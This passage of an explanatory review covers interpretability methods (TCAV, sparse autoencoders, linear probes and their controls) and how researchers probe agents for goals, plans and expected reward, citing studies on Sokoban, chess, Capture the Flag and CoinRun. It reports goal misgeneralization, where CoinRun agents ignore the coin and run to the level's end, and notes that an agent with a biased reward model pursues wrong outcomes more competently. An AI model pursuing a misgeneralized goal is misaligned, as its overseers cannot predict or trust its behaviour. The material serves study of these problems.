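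The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different proportions of wrong captions. They then removed the captions and measured each network's accuracy, which showed how much it had relied on the picture. TCAV scores closely followed this measure for the cab and cucumber classes. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. They chose correctly between two options only 52% of the time.

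TCAV complements ablation by predicting the effect of a very small change, which avoids the abnormal values that ablation can create. But the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of removing the concept. The direction can also capture more than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes.

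### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns a whole dictionary of directions without labels. The network with the cat neuron was also a sparse autoencoder, but Le and colleagues trained it on images. Here, researchers train a small second network on the activations of the one they are studying. The simplest version has two steps and a training objective:

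f = ReLU(E(h − b))
ĥ = Df + b
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The encoder E turns the activations h into a longer list f, which is mostly zeros. Each column of D is a direction in the dictionary, and f gives the strength of each one. The sum of the directions, weighted by these strengths, is ĥ, the reconstruction of h. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total strength, so λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity.

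The three directions for cats, cars and boats show why the penalty matters. They add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) could be one unit of "cat", or two of "cat" plus one each of "car" and "boat". Both combinations reconstruct the activations exactly, but their total strengths are 1 and 4, so the first has the smaller penalty.

A sparse description can undo some of the interference. For the picture of a cat and a car, reading each direction separately gave 0.5 for both "cat" and "car". The sparsest exact description of (0.5, 0.87) is one unit of each, which is correct. But the encoder computes only one weighted sum and a ReLU for each direction. No choice of weights makes it output 1 for "cat" when the cat is alone, with a car or with a boat, and 0 when the picture shows none of them.

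In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. For layer 3b, the autoencoder's dictionary had eight times as many directions as the part of the layer it described. Gorton tested these directions with drawn arcs and found the curve detectors that were missing from the neurons.

The dictionary also split some mixed neurons. Neuron 376, which responds to boundaries but prefers fur on one side, contributed to one direction for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. A neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles split into three directions, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. The double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions grew stronger. This would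 be expected if the double-curve direction were an artefact, but a strong enough penalty might also break up a genuine concept. Gorton presents the work as an early set of examples, not a systematic test.

### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

Recent work applies the method to larger image networks, mainly CLIP and DINOv2. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or class labels. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) learned about 16,000 directions for DINOv2. The five directions most associated with rabbits included separate ones for ears, body, face and paws.

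Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tried to measure whether dictionary units are purer than neurons. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly. A unit that responds only to koalas therefore scores higher than one that responds to both phones and rulers. In five layers of CLIP, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best dictionary unit scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the type and size of dictionary. Even when the dictionary had no more units than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its units scored higher than the neurons.

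In a test with 1,000 questions, people chose the higher-scoring of two sets of images as more focused on one thing 79% of the time. Agreement ranged from 56% for similar scores to 94% for scores that were far apart. But a unit that fired on only two nearly identical photographs would also score close to 1, so the best score in a large dictionary is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole.

Autoencoders with purer units reconstructed CLIP's activations less accurately. Pach and colleagues used autoencoders that limit the number of active units directly instead of penalising their strength. The reconstruction accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations with one active unit per image, 67% with 20, and 75% with 50.

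They also tested whether the directions affect behaviour, using LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a "pencil" unit, the poem began to mention the attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. In a larger test, they raised 1,000 units one at a time and asked the model to name what it saw in one word. The average similarity between that word and the unit's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the intervention closed much of the gap to a correct name. The language model therefore responds to these directions when they are raised artificially, but the tests don't measure how much it relies on them for ordinary photographs.

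### Dictionaries that change

Training an autoencoder again from a different random start often produces a different dictionary, although the dictionaries should match if they list the concepts the network uses. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 12,288 directions on a version of CLIP with 768 activations. With a standard autoencoder, only about 4,000 directions had close matches in the other runs.

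They traced part of the problem to the encoder's compromise. They generated artificial activations from a known dictionary, so they could compare the autoencoder's results with the true directions and strengths. When the true dictionary had 3,072 directions, all equally common, a standard autoencoder recovered them almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its estimates of their strengths had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true values. Keeping the learned directions but searching for the best sparse description of each input raised the correlation to 0.98. When the true dictionary had 12,288 directions, the average similarity fell to 0.37, and the search hardly helped because the learned directions were wrong.

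Choi and colleagues' own method therefore runs the search throughout training and has no encoder. It recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, and on CLIP it found about 9,000 repeatable directions instead of 4,000. The search makes training slower, and they tested the method only on fairly small models.

Repeatability is also a limited measure of quality. A version of the method without a penalty on near-duplicates scored higher for consistency on CLIP, but about three-quarters of its directions were duplicates. Two runs can also agree because both contain the same error.

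Even when a dictionary is repeatable, its directions depend on its size. In a dictionary with four times as many directions as CLIP has activations, Choi and colleagues found one direction for golden retrievers. In a dictionary with sixteen times as many, they found six, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Whether a golden retriever counts as one concept or several depends on the purpose, so it makes little sense to ask which dictionary is right. The number of directions in a dictionary therefore can't be used as a count of the network's concepts.

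The sparsity penalty can also make the unit for a general concept unreliable. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a photograph of a retriever activates each with strength 1, for a total of 2. A single direction of length 1 halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of only 1.41. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by including the "dog" direction in the "golden retriever" unit, after which the "dog" unit no longer activates on golden retrievers. Researchers call this absorption. Used as a detector, the "dog" unit would work well on most breeds but miss almost all golden retrievers.

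The more basic assumption that each concept is a direction may also be wrong. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that DINOv2 represents a concept as a region of activation space, defined by closeness to certain landmarks. If this is right, the directions found with dictionaries and linear probes are approximations.

### Dictionaries against labels

The most direct test is to compare a dictionary with human-labelled concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled for features such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled for objects. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on CLIP and DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 units. For each label, they chose up to three units and counted the concept as present if any of them was active. They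 scored the match with F1, which is high only when both precision and the hit rate are high. They then subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size, because larger dictionaries have more chances to match a label by luck.

On CLIP, every kind of autoencoder scored well below a linear probe trained on the same labels. The comparison favours the probe, which can weight every activation to fit the label, while the autoencoder is trained without labels and can use only three units. But it is the relevant comparison for detecting a known concept. CLIP's activations contained the information, but the autoencoders had not isolated it in a few units.

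Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the matched units respond to the concept itself. They used an image generator to change one feature of a bird in a photograph, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. Units for the added feature should switch on, and units for the removed feature should switch off. Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test even as they matched the labels better. For one common kind of autoencoder, the match on birds improved up to 2,048 units, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Units that match a label but don't respond to edits may instead respond to something that accompanies the feature, such as the species or the background. Moderate sizes gave the best balance overall, though the best size varied with the photographs and the kind of autoencoder.

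They also tried the purity score of Pach and colleagues on an untrained autoencoder and on random activations. The average score over all units was barely different from that of trained autoencoders. So the average is not good evidence that training found real concepts, though people may well agree with the score about individual units.

### Choosing a neuron, a probe or a dictionary

Single neurons are the right thing to study for tracing how a network computes something, because the weights connect neurons. This works best where the network applies a ReLU or a similar function to each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons. A transformer applies no such function to its running total. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a representation of this kind and adjust the surrounding weights to get a model that behaves identically but has completely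 different "neurons", so there is no particular reason to expect any one of them to represent a concept.

A probe is the better choice when the concept is known and labels are available. It uses the whole layer, its error rate can be measured on new examples, and so far it has detected labelled visual features better than a few dictionary units can. TCAV or an ablation of the probe's direction can then test whether the concept affects the network's answer.

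A dictionary is most useful when researchers don't know what to look for, or when a probe works and they want to know what it is detecting. Its units are best treated as candidates. Before relying on one, researchers should check that it reappears when the dictionary is retrained from a different random start and at a different size, then test it against fresh labels as they would any other detector.

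Researchers often already have labels for task outcomes, such as records of whether a door opened or tests passed. A probe is therefore the natural starting point, provided that the labels mean what the researchers think they mean.

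## Choosing an outcome to probe for and ruling out easier explanations

Suppose an agent has to push a box onto a marked square, and researchers want to know whether it represents the outcome. This could mean any of five things, and each needs its own labels.

| What to look for | Label for one moment in a run | What a successful probe finds |
|---|---|---|
| A state already reached | Whether the box is on the square now | Information about the present |
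| The goal's location or identity | Which square is the goal in this run | Information about the goal, whether or not the agent pursues it |
| Expected reward | The average reward from here on, over many runs | An estimate of how well things will go |
| A planned state or action | What the agent does later in this run | Information that predicts its behaviour |
| Eventual success | Whether this run ends with the box on the square | Information that predicts the result |

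### Labels for each kind of outcome

The software that runs a task can usually record the current state and the goal's location. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used both to label the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it navigated a grid written as text. They trained a probe to take the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell and output what the cell contained, such as a wall, the goal or the agent. Applying the probe to every cell produced a map of the grid.

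The probe's maps marked between 83% and 99% of the goals correctly, depending on the size of the grid, but they also marked neighbouring cells as goals, so their precision was low. Even on the largest grids, 15 by 15, the probe's best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true positions. The model therefore represents roughly where the agent and the goal are. But the prompt contains the whole grid, so representing these positions doesn't show that the model is trying to reach the goal.

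A goal probe also needs runs with goals in different places. If the goal is always in the same corner, a probe for the goal and a probe for that corner would have identical labels. Researchers must also decide whose goal they mean. Arghal and colleagues used the goal stated in the prompt, but the model didn't always head straight for it. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A probe for the goal in the prompt would not detect the model's attraction to the key.

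Expected reward is harder to label, because one run gives only one sample of it. The value of 0.8 for the corridor in the first section came from ten attempts, so its standard error is about 0.13. Researchers need many runs from each state, or a task small enough to calculate the value exactly. They also need new labels if the agent's policy changes. A successful probe finds an estimate of future reward but doesn't identify what the agent is trying to achieve, since a robot about to deliver a parcel and a robot about to reach its charger may expect the same reward.

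To probe for a plan, researchers use labels that record what the agent does later. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four marked squares. They labelled each square of the board with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never" if it would not. A second set of labels gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square. Researchers can fill in these labels only after the run has ended. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses a simpler label, which marks the box that the agent will move next.

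In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used the best future move as the label instead of the move the network would make. They kept only puzzles the network solved, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent the winning line in a puzzle it gets wrong. Their results therefore apply to positions where the network already plays well.

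Neither kind of label is the plan itself. A probe could learn to predict the route of a robot that always follows the wall on its left, even though the robot has no plan.

Eventual success is the simplest outcome to label, because each run either succeeds or fails. Researchers copy that label to every step of the run. They need both successes and failures on the same tasks so that the probe can't use task difficulty to predict the outcome. Even then, a signal that predicts failure could represent something else, such as the agent being stuck or having misread its instructions.

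### What an internally represented goal requires

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a policy as planning towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to "some favored set of outcomes", which are its goals.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state from the agent's observations, another predicts how an action will change the state, and the third predicts the reward in a given state. Before each action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted rewards. Suppose pushing the box left and then up has a predicted total of 0.9, while pushing it up first traps it against a wall and has a predicted total of 0.1. PlaNet will rank the first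 sequence higher. If the reward part has learned to recognise desirable outcomes reliably, those outcomes count as PlaNet's goals.

Because the parts are separate, an agent like this can predict well and still have the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward part is biased, better predictions can make things worse, because the agent pursues the wrong outcome more competently.

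A probe can show only that an agent's activations contain information about an outcome. The definition also requires the agent to predict which actions lead to that outcome, and to choose its actions because of those predictions. Like Freiesleben's account of representation, the definition depends on what the network does with the information. Suppose an agent has memorised the moves that solve one maze. A probe may find the location of the exit in its activations because the exit is visible on the screen. If researchers block the usual route, this agent will probably walk into the new wall, whereas an agent that plans should look for another route.

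Most agents do not have separate parts like PlaNet's. In 2022, Ngo and colleagues called it an open question how much a single network plans towards goals when it is trained only to act. Bush and colleagues later tested this in their Sokoban agent, which has no separate model of its environment. They required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and choose actions influenced by those plans.

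Their probes address the first requirement. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as we would expect if the agent was still improving its plan. When they put a wall across the planned route, the decoded plan changed to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the decoded plan changed in some levels but not in others. They also steered the agent onto longer routes by adding the probes' directions to its activations. This is good evidence of planning in one agent and one game, though the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples. The probes also decode only routes, and the researchers infer from where the routes end that the agent aims to put boxes on the marked squares.

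*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that this search is misguided because networks do not encode goals directly, and very different networks can pursue the same goal. The paper reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. A second classifier did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its weights.

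The experiment is weak evidence against probing. It compares the weights of separately trained networks, where the same neuron can have a different function in each. A probe compares the activations of one network on different inputs, so each neuron's position and connections stay the same. The networks in the experiment also only classified points, and it's unclear what a goal would be in such a network. But the argument is a good reason not to assume that a goal found in one agent will have the same form in another.

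### Controls for a probe

A probe on an agent's activations can be accurate because the answer is easy to get from the input. The probe can also compute the answer itself, or pick up a pattern that exists only in the researchers' data.

To check whether a probe could predict the outcome from the input alone, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw observation. Bush and colleagues did this for every square of the Sokoban board, and the probes on the agent's activations did far better. But the smallest of these baselines sees only one square, while the activations for that square can include information from all over the board. Beating it shows that the agent has gathered useful information in one place. Beating a baseline that uses the whole board is harder and gives stronger evidence.

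Researchers can also compare the trained network with an untrained copy, as in the search for the cat neuron. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where a chess piece would land on the third move of the winning line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The probe was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on the untrained copy. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can get some information from an untrained network, but most of its accuracy depends on the network's training.

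A probe can score almost as well on an untrained layer as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model. The probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained layer that received the same word-level inputs. Most words usually keep the same part of speech from one sentence to the next, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word.

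Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a verb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which tag. They then calculated the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For ELMo's first layer, the results were:

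| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity is also higher for the trained layer (31.4) than for the untrained one that nearly matched it (20.6).

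The table also shows why researchers limit a probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a rule it can learn. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights all helped. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help. But a probe can also be too simple. On 11-by-11 grids, Arghal and colleagues' linear probe missed most of the map, identifying 39.1% of the cells correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7%.

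In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's next ten moves from its activations. They compared decoders of different sizes, reasoning that a larger one should do better if the decoder were solving the maze itself. Just before the model acted, a two-layer decoder predicted the first move correctly 66% of the time, and a four-layer one did worse. The larger decoder may have overfitted the 3,000 training runs, however, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Their baseline, random guessing among four moves, is also easy to beat. Routes often continue in the same direction, so repeating one move would probably do better over several steps.

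Other researchers have criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore memorisation, which makes it a poor imitation of the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method, which uses the language model to produce the labels, scored 74% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the method learned very little. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising arbitrary tags takes many bits, so this measure penalises it without a separate control task.

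Probes trained on agents need controls for the shortcuts specific to that setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning, copied into another run, lets the model solve the task. States from early in the reasoning work more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state is. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. These probes can still learn how often states at each position succeed, but not which ones. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 comparisons, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another.

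Researchers also have to test on new tasks, because steps from one run are not independent. Fifty runs of 100 steps provide 5,000 examples but only 50 outcomes. If steps from the same run appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can learn to identify the run and output its label. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, therefore kept all variants of a puzzle in the same set. Some probes scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the training puzzles but only 0.24 to 0.31 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.17.

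None of these controls shows that the agent uses what the probe found. For that, researchers can remove the information and see what changes. If the probe's direction is v, with length 1, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h · v is 2, and h′ is (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and v is 0, so a probe along v now gives the same output for every input. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe works. They then compare the agent's behaviour with its behaviour when they remove random directions instead. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2021 and called it "amnesic probing".

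A related test is to replace the information. Arghal and colleagues could decode the map from a single layer, but nobody has shown that the model uses it there. When they replaced single-layer activations near the end of the prompt with activations from a grid where the agent or goal had moved, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

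### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through a building in a closed compartment behind its camera. Researchers train a probe to tell from the robot's activations whether it has delivered the parcel, and the probe is right on 95% of 1,000 test states. But most deliveries happen at about step 60, and the rule "delivered if the step count is above 60" is right 93% of the time.

A standard control task would not reveal the problem. If the researchers give each camera view a random label and the probe learns these labels with 60% accuracy, its selectivity is 35 points, which looks excellent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is too strong a conclusion here, because the control rules out memorised views but not reliance on the step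 count. If the researchers instead shuffle the real labels among states at the same step, a control probe can reach about 93% by learning which label is more common at each step, and selectivity falls to 2 points.

The next thing to check is the 70 states where the step rule is wrong. The probe makes 50 errors in total, which could happen in very different ways:

| | Right where the step rule is right (930 states) | Right where it is wrong (70 states) | Total |
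|---|---|---|---|
| Probe mostly follows the step count | 930 | 20 | 950 |
| Probe uses something else | 885 | 65 | 950 |

Even the second result could come from the view, since robots that have delivered early may be facing the exit. The researchers therefore collect pairs of states with the same step count and camera view. In one state the robot has delivered the parcel, and in the other it is still carrying it. The probe has to pick the state in which the parcel has been delivered. A probe that relies only on the step count and the view will be right half the time.

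With 200 pairs, chance would usually produce a score between 43% and 57%. A score of 52% is therefore no evidence that the probe detects delivery, whereas a score of 80% means it must be using something other than the step count and the view. The researchers should also train the probe on matched pairs, using other buildings. A probe trained on ordinary runs may rely on the step count because it is the easiest clue, even if the activations also contain a better one.

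The test makes sense only if the robot has something besides the camera view to tell the two states in a pair apart, such as a memory of the delivery. Otherwise, the two states produce identical activations and no probe can score above 50%. Even with such a memory, a probe that scores 80% may be detecting an empty compartment rather than a delivery. To rule this out, the researchers need to check that the probe doesn't label runs as deliveries when the parcel fell out on the way, leaving the compartment empty.

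### The path not taken

Sion's November 2026 study shows how hard these explanations can be to rule out. It tested whether a language model that chooses between two paths also represents the one it rejects. Each test world was a written set of rules linking arbitrarily named states, with rewards at the ends of the paths. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it had to answer A or B, and Sion recorded its activations just before the answer. Sion chose this model because it could do the task. It picked the better path in 48 of 60 harder worlds, while three other models did little better than chance even on easy ones.

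Sion first planned to probe for the final state on the rejected path. But in all 300 pilot worlds, that state had the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A program that found the smallest number would have scored perfectly without following any path, so Sion dropped the target before studying any activations.

The replacement was the second state on the rejected path, and the probe had to pick that state from six candidates. The worlds came in pairs with the same best choice but different rejected paths, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right in both. Guessing would score 1/6 × 1/6, or about 0.028. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's observed choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

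Despite this result, the model may represent the rejected path in a form the probe could not read. Sion found that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the model's choice. The probe compared the model's activations with a fixed representation of each name, taken out of context, and it had not learned to match the two. Simple linear probes, however, could read the model's choice almost perfectly, and the difference in reward between the paths with a score of about 0.93.

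Sion then represented each name by the model's activations at the point where the name appears in the prompt. The score on pairs rose to 0.69, but this does not establish the opposite conclusion, because a probe could identify the state on the rejected path without any information specific to that path. Only two states were two steps along a path, one on the chosen path and one on the rejected path, so a probe could find the chosen one and pick the other. A control that did this scored 0.82.

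Sion's next design blocked this shortcut. The rejected path now split into two branches of equal length, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two worlds in a pair differed in which branch led to the reward. The model's choice was the same in both worlds. Its activations at the names of the two candidate states were also the same, because those names came before the point where the two prompts first differed. A decoder that used only the choice and these activations would give the same answer for both worlds, so it would be right in exactly one.

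Scoring by pairs would have let a decoder beat chance here without any information about which branch leads to the reward. Two independent guesses are both right a quarter of the time, but a decoder that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds gets both right half the time. In a simulation, Sion's original test counted such a decoder as a success every time. Sion therefore scored each world separately, with chance at 0.50, and calculated significance from the averages of groups of related worlds.

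The first attempt was inconclusive because the probe failed a check on the chosen path. With more data and a different layer, it passed. It picked the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy, and identified which branch of the chosen path led to the reward with 0.756 accuracy. For the rejected path, its accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18), which is not significantly better than chance.

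Sion doesn't conclude that the model represents the rejected path, because this result could easily be due to chance. Accuracy reached 0.703 when the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, but the activations at the candidate names could also differ between the two worlds in that case. Even a clear success in the stricter test would not have shown that the model follows the path forwards, because it could instead work backwards from the rewards.

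Sion doesn't conclude that the representation is absent, either. The study used one model and one kind of probe, and recorded activations just before the answer. The probe passed checks involving the chosen path, but information about the rejected path might take a different form. The 95% interval for the main result, 0.480 to 0.557, makes it unlikely that there is a strong signal that this probe could read, but a weak one is still possible. Sion estimated that if the true accuracy is about 0.52, a new test with 600 groups of worlds would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the signal, and decided not to run one.

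## Reading goals and expected reward in agents

Sion looked for a state that the model had rejected and never reached. Most studies of agents begin with easier targets, such as the current state of a game.

### Flags and teammates

In the team video game Capture the Flag, a player scores by taking the flag from the other team's base and carrying it back to their own. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents at DeepMind to play it from the pixels on the screen and the points they scored, on a map that changed with every game. After about 450,000 games, the agents won more often than strong human players. *Science* published the work a year later (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*).

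The researchers first measured what probes could detect in an agent's whole hidden state, which includes its memory of the game so far. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments between 20 frames earlier and 20 frames later, then trained a linear probe for each of the resulting 200 features. They used 4.5 million game situations and tested each probe on games held out from its training. The probe for whether both flags lay dropped away from their bases had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for the same feature in a simpler agent that had trained only against itself.

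A probe can succeed on the questions about the future, such as "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", even if the agent has no plan. These questions seem closer to a goal than the others, but they cover only the next 20 frames, which is at most 1.3 seconds because the agent acts 15 times a second. Where a player will be that soon depends mostly on where it is already heading.

Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games and searched for the single neuron and threshold that identified each game situation most accurately. They called a neuron "distinctly selective" if its accuracy exceeded 97% over the 450,000 recorded steps. The main agent had four such neurons and the simpler agent had two. One was active if and only if a teammate was holding the flag, and DeepMind describes another that activates when the other team takes the agent's flag. After 45,000 games of training, a probe could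 identify such situations only from many neurons together. Single neurons that identified them appeared at around 200,000 games.

As with the cat neuron, accuracy alone isn't enough. If a teammate holds the flag in only 3% of steps, a probe that always answers "no" would also score 97%.

These neurons track the present state of the game, and the screen displays the status of the flags. For the neuron that signals an opponent holding a flag, Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels affected the activation most. At first, the pixels showing the opponent with the flag had the most effect. After the agent's team had tagged that opponent and the flag was back in its base, the pixels of the status display did. The neuron responds to different kinds of visual evidence for one situation, a little like the cell that responded to Halle Berry's face and her written name. But an agent can register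 that a teammate has the flag without trying to capture it, and the researchers don't report testing the agent with these neurons removed.

The agents also output a value, which estimates future reward rather than the chance of winning. Each agent had its own reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and the training procedure adjusted these rewards to produce more wins. Early on, picking up the opponents' flag carried a large reward. Later that reward shrank, and the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. A high value late in training might therefore mean that the agent is about to tag someone.

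### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, the agent starts at the left and has to get past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the far right. Jacob Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a convolutional network that takes one small image of the screen and outputs a policy and a value. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

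Hilton's group used attribution to trace the value back to objects on the screen. For each neuron in a middle layer, they calculated:

attribution = activation × average gradient of the value, as all the activations rise from zero to their actual levels

Averaging the gradient matters because a neuron's effect can level off. Suppose a coin neuron raises the value by 0.3 as its activation goes from 0 to 1, and has no effect above that. At an activation of 2, the gradient is 0, which makes the coin look irrelevant. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.15, and multiplying by 2 gives 0.3, the coin's full contribution. The attributions of all the neurons add up to the value minus what the network would output if the whole layer were at zero.

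The group then combined neurons whose attributions rose and fell together. This produced features for coins, saws and enemies. Most had the expected effect, with coins raising the value and enemies lowering it. The features also explained some errors. In one frame the value rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent's crouching figure for a saw.

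One test of the saw feature was to edit the weights so that later layers no longer received it. The share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies barely changed. When the saws were made invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.2% of levels to them, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. The paper does not report a similar edit for the coin.

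The attributions made sense only when the agent had trained on many levels. An agent trained on 100 levels finished only about 63% of new ones, and its value estimate rose smoothly through each training level, as if it had memorised the number of steps to the end, which is the same problem as the delivery robot's step count. Two researchers judged about 20% of this agent's features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. However, they could partly guess which agent each feature came from.

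Although there were many levels, the coin was always at the end of the level, next to a long wall. Hilton's group saw that this could distort the attributions. If the value should rise by two points when the end comes into view, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Both would give nearly the same values in training.

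In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels, where the coin is at the end, and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The group also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it did the same.

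An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only moved right, jumping or dropping at random, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco's group also repeated the attribution analysis on levels with moved coins. The coin mostly no longer raised the value, and the coin feature had broken up into several features that mixed coins with saws or coloured ground. Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but had several doubts about the attribution results:

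- The published agent came from an older version of the game, which shows the agent's speed in the corner of the screen. The test levels lacked this display, so they differed from the training levels in more than the position of the coin.
- The group had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to measure their attributions. A coin feature might still have affected the value, but too weakly for the method to select it.
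- A weaker attribution could mean that the coin feature was less active or that the value depended on it less. Hilton thought both were probably true.
- The pictures that illustrate a feature show its strongest activations, so a feature that gives coins only a small weight may still appear to be full of them.

Another test in the paper avoids most of these problems because it needs no features. Langosco and colleagues compared the value on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier agent's jump from 95% to 98%, because that jump was small and happened next to a wall.

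They then made the end wall permeable. The value was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. In this kind of agent, the value output helps to train the policy but doesn't choose the actions, so the two can differ. The value had come to depend on the wall, while the policy had learned to keep moving right. Treating the highest-value state as the agent's goal would have given the wrong prediction of where it was going.

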